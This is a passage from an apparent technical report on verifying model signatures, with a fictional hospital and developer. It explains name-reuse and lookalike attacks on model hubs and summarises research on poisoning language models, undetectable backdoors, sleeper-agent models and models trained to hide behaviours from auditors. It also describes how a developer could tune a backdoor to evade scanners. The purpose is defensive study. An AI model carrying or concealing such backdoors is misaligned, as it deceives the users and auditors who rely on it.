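Everything in the new `model.sig` is true. Rowan controls that account, he signed that manifest, and the hashes match the files. Alder's monitor raises no alarm because it searches the log for Alder's identity, and Rowan used his own.

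The hospital can stop this only with a verification policy. In its simplest form, the policy gives each model m a set R(m) of permitted signers, each a pair of an identity and the provider that confirms it. The program accepts the model if

the signature and hashes pass, and (identity, provider) is in R(m).

If R(m) contains every possible pair, the second condition excludes nobody, so any valid signature passes. The table shows four policies for Alder's model. The last column is about a trainee at Alder who signs an unfinished experiment as trainee@alder.example, also through Google.

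| Whom the hospital accepts | Alder's release | Rowan's altered copy | The trainee's experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a valid signature | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Anyone who logged in through Google | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Any address ending in @alder.example | Accept | Reject | Accept |
| releases@alder.example, through Google | Accept | Reject | Reject |

A policy that names only the company is still too loose, because the trainee works for Alder. On the certificate route, a policy that accepts any certificate from Beech, Alder's certificate authority, works like the second row, because Rowan can buy a certificate from Beech in his own name.

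Rowan could also sign Alder's files without changing them. His signature would show that he had the files, not that he made them, and a verifier would have no cryptographic reason to prefer Alder's signature to his.

Quantised copies make this a practical problem. As *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* points out, their publisher is usually not the model's developer, and a valid signature doesn't show that the conversion was honest (Assumption 1). Alder may have allowed anyone to publish compressed versions but endorsed none of them. The hospital then has to decide whose conversions to accept.

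### Four places to find the expected signer

The signing library has no default signer, so the hospital has to find the right one itself. It could look up the signing address on Alder's website, but it then trusts that it has found the right website, that the site's web certificate is sound and that nobody else can edit the page. A link from Alder's site to a hub account is good evidence that the account is Alder's, but a link from the hub page to Alder's site is no evidence, because anyone can link there. The hospital also shouldn't copy the address from a README beside the model, since someone who replaced the model could have replaced the README too.

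Some badges on a model hub's pages mean that the hub has checked which company owns an account, and others mean only that the files have a valid signature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment on Google's hub Kaggle, in which the hub signed each model during upload with the uploader's Kaggle identity. The hub then checked the signature itself and displayed a "signed" status.

The case study goes too far in saying that this status "confirms the model's authenticity" and ends the guessing about whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. A spoofed account can also upload models, and the hub would sign them under that account's name, so the user still has to read the name and know whether it belongs to Meta. The design also included access controls so that only authorised users could sign for an organisation, but these help only if the hub has checked that the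 organisation is what its name suggests. A hospital that relies on the badge trusts the hub to store the files, identify the signer and report the check correctly. The design also allowed users to download the signature and run the check themselves, in which case they would not have to trust the hub as much.

An allow-list is an organisation's own table of approved publishers and their signing identities. One careful employee can confirm Alder's address by telephone, and everyone else at the hospital can then rely on the entry. The hospital must therefore trust that employee's research and everyone who can edit the list. Keeping the list complete may take considerable work. The 198 popular repositories of quantised models examined in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* came from 61 publishers, and a hospital that wanted access to all the repositories would have to investigate every publisher.

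Finally, the hospital's program could record the signer of the first release and require the same signer afterwards. Engineers call this trust on first use, and SSH, a common tool for logging in to remote computers, handles new servers this way. This needs no preparation, and the program detects any later change of signer. But the hospital takes the first download entirely on trust. If Rowan's copy arrives first, the program will keep accepting releases signed by Rowan and reject those signed by the real Alder.

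### Lookalike names

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text, under the name openai/privacy-filter on Hugging Face. The Hacker News (2026) reported that within weeks another repository, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, had copied its description word for word. The copy delivered software that steals passwords from Windows computers.

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns typical of automatic generation, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. The download count therefore doesn't show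 how many people the fake deceived, and neither number was a reason to trust it.

The fake page linked to OpenAI's real documentation, but a user could not have learned from that link who ran the repository.

Signing alone would not have exposed the fake, because its publisher could have signed it with their own account. A program that expected OpenAI's signing identity would have rejected that signature, since programs compare identities character by character. But a user who mistook "Open-OSS" for OpenAI's open-source department might have copied the impostor's identity into the policy, and every later check would then have accepted the fake.

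Some of the four sources would have worked better than others in this case. OpenAI's website would have led users to the right repository. An allow-list would have helped if someone had filled it in before the fake appeared. Trust on first use would not have protected anyone who found the fake first. A badge would have helped only if it showed that the hub had checked the organisation, and if users noticed when it was missing.

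Lookalikes can also fool a company's own employees. A security researcher registered an unverified Hugging Face organisation in a company's name, and employees joined it, believing it was official. If employees upload real work to such an account, its contents become harder to tell from the company's own.

A loosely written policy can also let the program accept the wrong signer. If the hospital accepts any address that contains "alder.example", it will accept releases@alder.example.net, which Alder doesn't own. The program should compare the whole address.

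### Names that change hands

A correctly spelled name can also change owners. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) studied this on Hugging Face for Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Hugging Face identifies each model by its publisher's account name and the model's name, as in Alder/model-1. If a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name. A stranger can then recreate the old model name under it, and programs that download the model by name will fetch the stranger's files.

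Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services that offer models from Hugging Face, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In each case they

1. looked for models in the service's list whose publishers had deleted their accounts,
2. registered one of the abandoned account names,
3. uploaded a model under the original name, containing code that would let them control the computer running it, and
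4. deployed the model through the service.

Both times, they gained access to the machine's environment and then removed the harmful code. On Vertex AI, their access was limited to an isolated container. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the deployed model's service, which gave them initial access to a customer's cloud environment.

Vertex AI had put a green check mark beside the models it offered to show that Google had verified they could run on the service. The mark was easy to misread as approval of a model's publisher. Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared and blocks their deployment. The researchers also found several reusable names on Kaggle and thousands of open-source projects that referred to such names. They did not count how many strangers had carried out the attack, so their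 research shows that it works but not how common it is.

A policy that expects releases@alder.example, confirmed by Google, would stop this attack, because whoever registers "Alder" on Hugging Face doesn't get Alder's email account. The protection is much weaker if the hub is the identity provider, as in the Kaggle experiment, because the new owner of the name could log in as "Alder" and obtain a genuine signature under it. A hub can prevent this by never reissuing a name, or by identifying each account in its tokens with a permanent number that verifiers also check.

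Email addresses have the same weakness. If Alder closes and lets its domain expire, a stranger can buy alder.example, create the address releases@alder.example and try to open a new account with that address. If the provider accepts it, the stranger's signatures will satisfy the hospital's policy. Alder's old releases remain valid, so the hospital should keep the identity in its policy but accept only signatures dated before Alder closed. That requires trustworthy timestamps (Assumption 5).

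Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning, which here means asking for one fixed version of a model instead of whatever the name currently points to. On Hugging Face each version has an identifier computed from its contents, so a stranger's repository can't match the identifier of Alder's genuine release. Pinning helps only with releases the hospital already knows, because the hospital needs a new identifier from a reliable source for every update. The researchers also suggest keeping a checked copy in storage the hospital controls and searching the hospital's programs for old model names, which can be overlooked in default settings and comments.

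### A company that is renamed or bought

Abandoned names are especially dangerous after one company buys another. Saraf and Balassiano give a fictional example in which a dental software company buys another, moves the acquired company's models to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old names to the new ones, so customers' programs keep working without an update. If a stranger then registers the old account name and uploads models under the old names, the stranger's files take priority over the redirect, and customers have no reason to check because their programs never stopped working.

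If the seller simply deletes its models without moving them, customers see an error, which at least prompts someone to ask what happened.

Suppose the fictional company Cedar buys Alder and signs future releases as models@cedar.example. The hospital's program will correctly reject those releases because its policy does not list Cedar. Someone at the hospital then has to decide whether to add Cedar, and an attacker could send much the same announcement of the change that Cedar would.

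Before the old account closes, Alder can use its old identity to sign a statement that names the new signer and the date of the change. The hospital verifies that statement under its existing policy. It should still phone someone it knows at Alder, because a thief with Alder's login could sign the same statement. From the date of the change, the policy accepts Cedar's signatures on new releases and stops accepting new signatures from Alder. Cedar should keep the old hub account and internet domain indefinitely, because releasing either name lets a stranger claim it.

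The four sources handle this change differently. Alder's website may redirect to Cedar's, which helps if the right people still control the site. A hub's redirect may hide the change completely. An allow-list stays out of date until somebody edits it. Trust on first use raises the same alarm for a takeover as for an attack, so staff who learn to dismiss it will also dismiss it during an attack.

A signature cannot show what Cedar bought. If Alder's models went to one company and its name to another, both companies might sign releases in good faith, and the hospital would have to read contracts or ask lawyers to learn which one has the right to sign the models.

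### Sigstore's policy questions, answered for Alder

Sigstore's documentation lists eight questions that a policy should answer and notes that the answers depend on the setting. A small organisation might require one fixed signer, while a large package repository has to manage signers who change often. The hospital could answer these questions for Alder as follows.

| Sigstore's question, in brief | The hospital's answer for Alder |
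|---|---|
| How do you identify the file? | By Alder's release name and the manifest's hash on Alder's signed list, and never by the hub's page title |
| Who may sign it? | releases@alder.example and nobody else at Alder |
| Which identity providers do you accept? | Google only, because Alder logs in there |
| Do the providers check who their customers really are? | The hospital assumes not, and confirms the address by telephone with a contact named in its contract |
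| Do the providers handle stolen accounts? | The provider may restore the account, but Alder must separately withdraw anything the thief signed |
| Do you accept bare public keys? | Not for Alder, so that every accepted signature has a named account and a log entry |
| Which Sigstore service do you trust, and where do its keys come from? | The public service, with keys supplied and updated by the verification software |
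| How do you handle revocation? | The program reads Alder's list of withdrawn models before each load |

Some answers would be different for another developer. The hospital could reasonably accept a bare key if a supplier used its own long-lived key and had given the hospital the public key in person.

The list doesn't ask what to do with a model that has no signature, which most policies will have to decide often.

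### How many models have signatures

Signing is most widely adopted where the hub's owner also publishes the models. Every model that NVIDIA publishes in its NGC catalogue has a signature, according to a reference in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*. This is only weak evidence of whether other developers sign their models.

Kaggle's position is less clear. In July 2025 OpenSSF wrote that it had integrated its signing standard into hubs "such as NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle", but the same article calls the Kaggle work an experiment and a prototype. It doesn't say how many models were signed, and Kaggle does not appear to have announced a general service since.

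Each model on Hugging Face is a Git repository, so developers can upload a `model.sig` like any other file. IBM, for example, signs its Granite models. But according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage*, Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, and many repositories offer limited cryptographic assurance about where a model came from.

Nobody appears to have published a measured share of models that are signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reports that an outsider could exactly rebuild 0 of 198 popular quantised models from the information recorded with them. Readers could mistake this for a signing rate, but a model can fail that test and still have a valid signature. There is also no published count of users who check signatures, which matters more because a signature protects users only if someone checks it. Unlike signing,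 which is visible in the repository, checking a signature leaves no public trace.

A break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why checking would be useful. An intruder got into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models. It makes a stronger claim about the company's container images and software packages, which it describes as "verified clean". Staff used AI programs to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the disclosure doesn't explain how they checked the model files or mention signatures.

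Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, relays Hugging Face's finding that no unauthorised change or package had gone out through its software supply chain. He cautions that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't show that the intruder lacked write access. Hugging Face's conclusion may well be right, but users have to rely on its investigation. The hospital could have checked Alder's model for itself if Alder had signed it with an identity that Hugging Face didn't control.

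### Models without a signature

If `model.sig` is missing, the signing library has nothing to verify, but ordinary loading programs don't need the file. Saraf and Balassiano show the usual command for fetching a model, which takes the publisher's and model's names and downloads the latest version by default. They describe no signature check at any step in the two cloud services, and both services ran the replaced models.

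This gives an attacker an easier option than signing. Rowan can alter Alder's weights, delete `model.sig` and upload the rest. If the hospital checks signatures only when they are present, it won't check his upload.

| What the hospital does with unsigned models | Alder's signed release | Alder's model, altered, signature deleted | Honest unsigned model from a small laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
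| Loads them | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| Shows a warning | Loads | Warning | Warning |
| Refuses them all | Loads | Refused | Refused |
| Refuses them if the named publisher always signs | Loads | Refused | Loads |

Warnings about missing signatures are useful only when they are rare. Suppose the hospital's researchers download 1,000 models a year, including one unsigned, tampered copy. If 5 per cent of the 999 genuine models are signed, the researchers see about 950 warnings, only one of which is for the tampered copy. If 99 per cent are signed, they see about 11. Low adoption of signing therefore weakens the protection even for users who are willing to check.

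Refusing everything unsigned would solve this, but it could currently exclude much of what researchers want to use. The policy in the last row is a workable compromise. The hospital records which publishers always sign, and treats a missing signature from one of them as a failed check. Alder can help by announcing that it has signed every release since a certain date. The policy doesn't catch Rowan if he uploads the altered model under an invented publisher's name, but then he can't benefit from Alder's reputation.

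For unsigned models, the hospital can compare the weights with those of known models. Cisco's Model Provenance Kit, which Help Net Security describes, estimates whether two models share an origin. It first compares their architectures and, if the result is unclear, looks for patterns in the weights that survive further training. Cisco supplies fingerprints of about 150 base models from 20 publishers. In a test on 111 pairs, the kit classified 107 correctly. It missed three related pairs and wrongly linked one unrelated pair, according to the published rates.

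The kit could show that a model advertised as Alder's is unrelated to Alder's weights, but not that a copy is unaltered, because Cisco designed it to recognise modified descendants. Rowan's backdoored model would correctly appear as a close relative of the original. An impostor could also easily pass the architecture comparison by copying Alder's configuration file.

### Who can check

The hospital's program can immediately check whether the signer matches the policy, but it can't check whether the policy names the right signer. If somebody entered Rowan's address in the policy by mistake, the program accepts Rowan's models and rejects Alder's, and the hospital may not notice the mistake until a genuine Alder release fails.

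Hospital staff can test whether the policy excludes anyone by having an employee sign a harmless copy of a model with a personal account. The program should reject it. They can also delete `model.sig` to test whether the program requires a signature. Both tests take minutes and need no help from Alder. Staff have to ask Alder to confirm that the address is correct, through a channel they found independently of the model.

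Alder knows its own signing identity, so it can spot a wrong one in a policy that a customer shows it. It can also search hubs for accounts that resemble its own. But Alder can't see which signer most of its users' programs expect.

Hubs can detect problems that outsiders can't see, such as an old account name passing to a new owner. They can also retire abandoned names and tell users when a model's owner changes. Because the names are public, outside researchers can find some lookalikes and abandoned names later, as HiddenLayer and Unit 42 did. But researchers usually can't judge whether an unknown signer had Alder's permission, which only Alder can confirm.

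## Assumption 7: the signer is honest and knows what is being signed

If the first six assumptions hold, the hospital knows that Alder signed this model, but not whether Alder described it truthfully or knew the truth about it. Sigstore likewise says its signatures do not guarantee that the signer should have signed a file or that the file is "good".

### Four signers with the same signature

The table shows four versions of Alder. Each signs a release and describes it as a safe general language model.

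| Alder is | What happened before the signing | Who knows about the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and right | Staff trained the model as described | There is no fault |
| Honest but mistaken | A stranger planted harmful text in the training data, and Alder missed it | The stranger |
| Betrayed or coerced | An employee altered the training, or a government ordered Alder to | The employee, or the few people who carried out the order |
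| Deceitful | Managers had a backdoor built in | The managers and whoever built it |

The hospital's check succeeds in all four cases.

Alder could honestly sign a model without knowing that its training data had been altered. Large language models learn from text collected on the public web, where anyone can publish. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes one way an attacker can tamper with this data. Some large datasets are spread over many servers, whose internet domains sometimes expire. An attacker can buy an expired domain and supply altered data to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

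Researchers used to assume that such an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that are set during training). They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

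The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. That was 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need well over a thousand years to check that much data.

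A backdoor that produces gibberish is conspicuous and fairly harmless, and today's leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of documents again mattered more than the percentage. Alder therefore can't assume that a larger dataset dilutes the danger.

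An insider can tamper with a model more easily than a stranger because he already has access. Reese and colleagues mention a news report that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, sabotaged model training by altering code, though they note that little information is available. If Alder compares hashes before signing (Assumption 3), it will catch an employee who swaps the weights after testing, but not one who interferes during training, because the tested model already contains his change.

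Governments can also demand signatures. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write iPhone software that would remove some protections against guessing a passcode. Apple would have had to sign it, since iPhones run only system software that Apple has signed. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after it found another way into the phone. A signature made under that order would still have been genuine. If a government gave Alder a similar order and forbade it to tell anyone, the hospital would see an ordinary release.

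### From "Alder signed it" to "the model is safe"

According to Help Net Security's *Why SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don't tell you*, an opinion piece, most security programmes assume that signed software is safe. Written out in full, the usual argument for this is:

1. Alder signed this model.
2. A signature makes the signer answerable for what it signed.
3. An answerable developer will not ship a harmful model.
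4. Therefore the model is safe.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true.

Premise 1 is true if the first six assumptions hold, but "Alder" is a company with many employees. The engineer who approves the signature can confirm that the hash matches the tested file, though she may know nothing about how her colleagues collected the data.

Premise 2 requires more than a signature. Someone has to notice the harm and show that the model caused it. A real person or company has to be behind the signing account, and a customer, court or regulator has to be able to act against them. A hospital with a contract meets many of these conditions. Someone who downloads a free model signed from an anonymous email account meets almost none of them, and licences for free models commonly exclude liability.

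Premise 3 is false if Alder is honest but mistaken. Being answerable gives Alder a reason to test carefully, but a careful developer can still miss 250 documents.

A deceitful Alder would compare what it gains from the backdoor with what it stands to lose. Let G be the gain, L the loss if Alder is held to account, d the chance that somebody discovers the backdoor, and a the chance that a discovered backdoor is traced to Alder. If Alder cares only about money, the risk deters it when

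d × a × L > G.

Suppose G is 5 million dollars and L is 100 million, and that a signature raises a from 30 to 90 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss without a signature | Expected loss with a signature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 0.6 million | 1.8 million |
| 10 per cent | 3 million | 9 million |

The signature triples the expected loss in both rows, but it deters Alder only in the second. How well it deters depends on how likely someone is to find the backdoor, which the signature does not affect. Even when discovery is likely enough to deter Alder, the signature might not deter a developer working for a hostile government.

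### A signer who blames a thief

Suppose Alder is dishonest and signs a backdoored model on 1 March. In September a researcher finds the backdoor, and Alder claims that somebody stole its signing key in February and that it never made this release.

The hospital can't disprove Alder's denial from `model.sig`, because a thief's signature with the same key would be just as valid. So premise 2 depends on Assumption 3. A signature makes Alder accountable only to the extent that people believe nobody else could have made it. How easily Alder can deny the signature depends on how it signs.

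| How Alder signs | What Alder has to claim | What could contradict the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Key in a file | Somebody copied the file | Very little |
| Key in a hardware module | Somebody reached a machine that can request signatures | The module's list of requests, if Alder could not edit it |
| Login | Somebody took over the account | The public log entry, and the identity provider's record of the device that logged in |

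Alder's own conduct may be better evidence than any of these. If Alder announced the model, kept it on its official page and answered customers' questions about it for six months, a stolen key would not explain that. The denial is much more believable if the backdoored model only appeared on a mirror, but a deceitful Alder could arrange that. It could even leak its own key on purpose so that it could later disown any signature.

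An early cut-off date is the right choice after a real theft (Assumption 5), but it also helps a liar. Alder can choose a date in February to disown the March release and look careful. Investigators might never determine whether the theft was real. If Alder really was robbed, it can't prove its innocence either.

A contract can close much of this gap. It could make Alder responsible for everything signed with its key until it reports a theft, and require Alder to watch the public log and report within two days any signature it doesn't recognise. If a March signature was in the log and Alder said nothing until September, its silence would count against it. Watching the log doesn't work for a long-lived key unless Alder also logs the signatures made with that key.

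### What a signature does to a liar

A defender of signing can accept all of this and reply that signatures are meant to make lies attributable, not to detect them. Once somebody finds the backdoor, the hospital can produce the exact files and Alder's signature over their hashes. Alder can't claim that the hospital altered the model, or quietly replace the files and say they were always harmless. The signature also protects an honest Alder if a customer blames it for a model that somebody else modified.

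The signature also narrows the list of suspects. If an unsigned model contains a backdoor, anyone who handled it between the training computers and the hospital's disk could have planted it, including the hub's staff and anyone who broke into the hub. If the model has a valid signature, investigators can concentrate on people who could change it before Alder signed it or who could sign as Alder. One proven lie also casts doubt on everything else Alder has signed, which gives Alder more reason to be honest.

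A public log makes it harder to target one victim. If the hospital requires a log entry, Alder can't give it a special backdoored version without leaving an entry that matches no public release. Such an entry would also expose a secret government order to prepare that version. But Alder can avoid leaving one by giving everyone the same backdoored model and using the trigger only against the hospital.

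This reply is correct, and it is probably the best practical reason to sign models, because a signature clears most outsiders of suspicion. But this helps only if somebody finds the fault. The hospital has the complete weights, so it might hope to find the fault itself.

### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a malicious trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in some classifiers, which are models that choose between answers, such as whether a bank should grant a loan. The trainer keeps a secret key to the backdoor. With it, she can reverse the decision on any application by altering it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

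Write h for a classifier from the honest training procedure and h′ for one from the malicious procedure. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test D, the difference

|Pr[D(h) = "backdoored"] − Pr[D(h′) = "backdoored"]|

is negligible, in the sense used under Assumption 1. In the *black-box* version the test can only submit inputs and look at the answers. In the *white-box* version it can also read all the weights. The paper has a theorem for each.

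**Black-box theorem.** If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), every training procedure for classifiers has a backdoored counterpart that no efficient black-box test can detect. To create the backdoor, the trainer builds a digital signature check into the classifier. The check treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Only the trainer can produce inputs with valid signatures, for the same reason that only Alder can sign as Alder.

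Someone with the weights might notice the signature check, since the construction does not hide it, but even they can't efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ.

**White-box theorem.** If certain lattice problems are hard, one particular learning method has a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and the training data. The method, called Random Fourier Features, classifies an input x by the sign of

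w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + w_m cos(2π(g_m·x + b_m)).

An honest trainer draws the vectors g and the numbers b at random and learns only the weights w from data. The malicious trainer also picks a secret vector s. She draws each g so that it looks random but g·s is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then moves every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. For example, if g·x + b = 0.1 and g·s = 3.5, the cosine changes from 0.81 to −0.81. The sum of the terms therefore changes sign too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer. Telling these vectors g from honest ones is at least as hard as finding short vectors in arbitrary lattices, which lack the repeating structure that Anthropic's November algorithm exploits.

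The trainer in this second construction runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. A proof that the training ran correctly would therefore miss the backdoor unless it also covered the randomness.

The white-box theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer, so it does not cover Alder's language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that such networks avoid complications that arise between the layers of deeper ones. Anyone who has both an altered input and the original can get the key by subtracting one from the other. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

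Later work is closer to practical models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) deal with pre-trained image classifiers. For language models, the known construction with full white-box guarantees relies on a cryptographic technique that is still far too slow to use. A more practical design from 2024 makes the trigger infeasible to find but doesn't fully hide that a backdoor exists.

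Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, go further for one class of deep networks. They assume that

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers to m,
- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and
- the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range.

The trainer's secret is a vector z. Adding z to any input gives a quite different input that the network treats as almost the same. Even a test with unlimited computing power can distinguish the backdoored network from an honest one with an advantage of at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms.

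Every honestly trained network of this kind also contains pairs of different inputs that it confuses, but nobody can feasibly find them. The difference is that a dishonest trainer knows how to find them, and the weights contain almost no evidence of that knowledge.

A stranger who poisons Alder's data has less power than a dishonest Alder. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training. The attacker can't install a rule that is too hard to learn this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this.

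The argument assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which are hard to get before an attack. It also concerns working out the rule rather than noticing that a backdoor exists. A dishonest developer can choose the weights and the randomness as well as the labels.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an older version of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that turns the source code people write into a program the computer can run. His attack went like this:

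1. Change the compiler so that, when it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Change it again so that, when it compiles its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. Compile this version, then delete both changes from the source code.

Anyone who reads the source code of the compiler or the login program now finds nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one contains the backdoor. A signature on the compiled program would still verify.

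Alder's training data and code are like a program's source code, and its weights are like the compiled program. Publishing honest data and code would not prove that the weights came from them. A backdoor in a compiler can also pass to later compilers built with it, much as a backdoor in a model can pass to models fine-tuned from it.

Thompson's case is easier to inspect, because an expert can read a compiled program instruction by instruction with independent tools, or rebuild it with a second compiler and compare the results. Nobody can read billions of weights that way, and in the white-box construction even the algorithm, the data and the weights together would not reveal the backdoor. Thompson suggested that trusting the people who wrote a program may matter more than trusting a statement that it contains no hidden code, and a signature at least helps the hospital know who those people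 are.

### What scanners and audits have found

Researchers have found many backdoors that they planted themselves, and no known theorem shows that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable. In 2024 a team at Anthropic trained models that behaved well until a trigger appeared. The triggers included a marker word and the current year in the model's instructions, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) recounts. Several standard kinds of safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Later studies have tested whether people can find such behaviour without knowing the trigger.

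Reese and colleagues' report covers TrojAI, a programme on detecting backdoors in AI models that the US intelligence community's research agency started in 2020. Statistical analysis of the weights worked best on small models and became much weaker on large ones. Searching for an input that sets off the backdoor worked better as models grew, but took far more computing. Detectors often overfitted to the models they were trained on, and nobody could be certain that a repair had removed a backdoor completely. The programme did not test models above about seven billion parameters.

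Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. The scanner uses special markers from the model's chat format to get the model to repeat fragments of its training data, which often include the poisoned examples. It then tests suspicious phrases from these fragments for three signs of a trigger: the model's attention focuses on the phrase almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, its output becomes nearly deterministic, and parts of the phrase also set off the backdoor.

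*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models with fixed outputs and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in ten would still flag none about a quarter of the time. Microsoft says that backdoors with varied outputs, such as insecure code, are harder to reconstruct.

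Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a model has a backdoor. The scanner missed 5 of 41, about 12 per cent, so after a clean scan the chance falls to

(0.01 × 0.12) ÷ (0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99) ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12 per cent. This calculation suits the honest but mistaken Alder. A deceitful Alder can run the published method on its own model and change the backdoor until the scanner misses it. The chance then stays near 1 per cent, however many clean scans the hospital runs.

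Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, shows how this could happen. A statistic computed from the weights, without running the model, recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. In eight models trained to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first at some places in the network, but no longer in the overall ranking. Khilar describes this remaining failure but does not fix it.

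Other methods find phrases related to a trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a public copy of Anthropic's experiment in which the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. Its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An auditor would know which subject to investigate but would still have to find the exact trigger.

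*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a full audit. The researchers trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit it. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0 per cent with the best tool, in which another model wrote many text openings for the audited model to continue. Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. It largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations with the stronger concealment method.

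A stronger investigator would probably do better than Haiku 4.5. But the agent knew that every model was hiding something. An auditor of Alder's model would not know whether there was anything to find, and would have to decide when to stop looking.

Even finding a trigger doesn't show who is to blame. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy fields, and attackers may be able to exploit these. A researcher who finds a trigger in Alder's model has shown that the description was wrong, but still needs Alder's records to tell whether the cause was an accidental flaw, poisoning by an outsider, sabotage by an insider or a deliberate backdoor.

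### Signing a file and signing a claim

Besides the manifest, Alder can sign attestations about how it made the model or how well the model performs. The cryptography is the same, but the hospital can check much less of an attestation's content.

| What Alder signs | What the hospital can check | What it has to believe |
|---|---|---|
| "These are the files" | Everything, by computing the hashes | Nothing further about the files' identity |
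| "We trained it on this dataset" | That a copy of the dataset has the stated hash | That Alder used this dataset and nothing else |
| "It scored 87 per cent on this test" | The score, if the test is public and the hospital can run it | That Alder did not train the model on the answers |
| "You may use it under this licence" | The wording, and that Alder offered it | That Alder had the right to offer it |
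| "We know of no backdoor" | Nothing directly | That Alder looked properly and is telling the truth |

A licence differs from the other statements because Alder grants rights by making it. The signature is good evidence of the grant, but Alder can't grant rights that belong to the maker of its base model or the owners of its training data.

Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, propose a chain of signed manifests from the dataset to the model. The dataset's maker signs a manifest for it, and the training software also has a signed manifest. The developer checks both before training, then signs a manifest for the model. A user could in principle trace the model back to its sources through these records. The scheme would detect changes made to the dataset after its maker signed it.

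If a dataset already contained a poisoned web page when its maker signed it, the hash will authenticate that page along with the rest of the data. Stokes and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that if the hashes authenticate the data, software and model, "the system's integrity is assured".

Signed claims are more useful when someone other than Alder makes them. If an independent laboratory runs the tests and signs the results with its own key, Alder can't invent the score, and a false score would require the laboratory to lie or make a mistake. The laboratory's statement has to include the hash of the model it tested, or Alder could attach the statement to a different model. The hospital also has to ask who paid the laboratory, which the signature does not show.

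### Who can check

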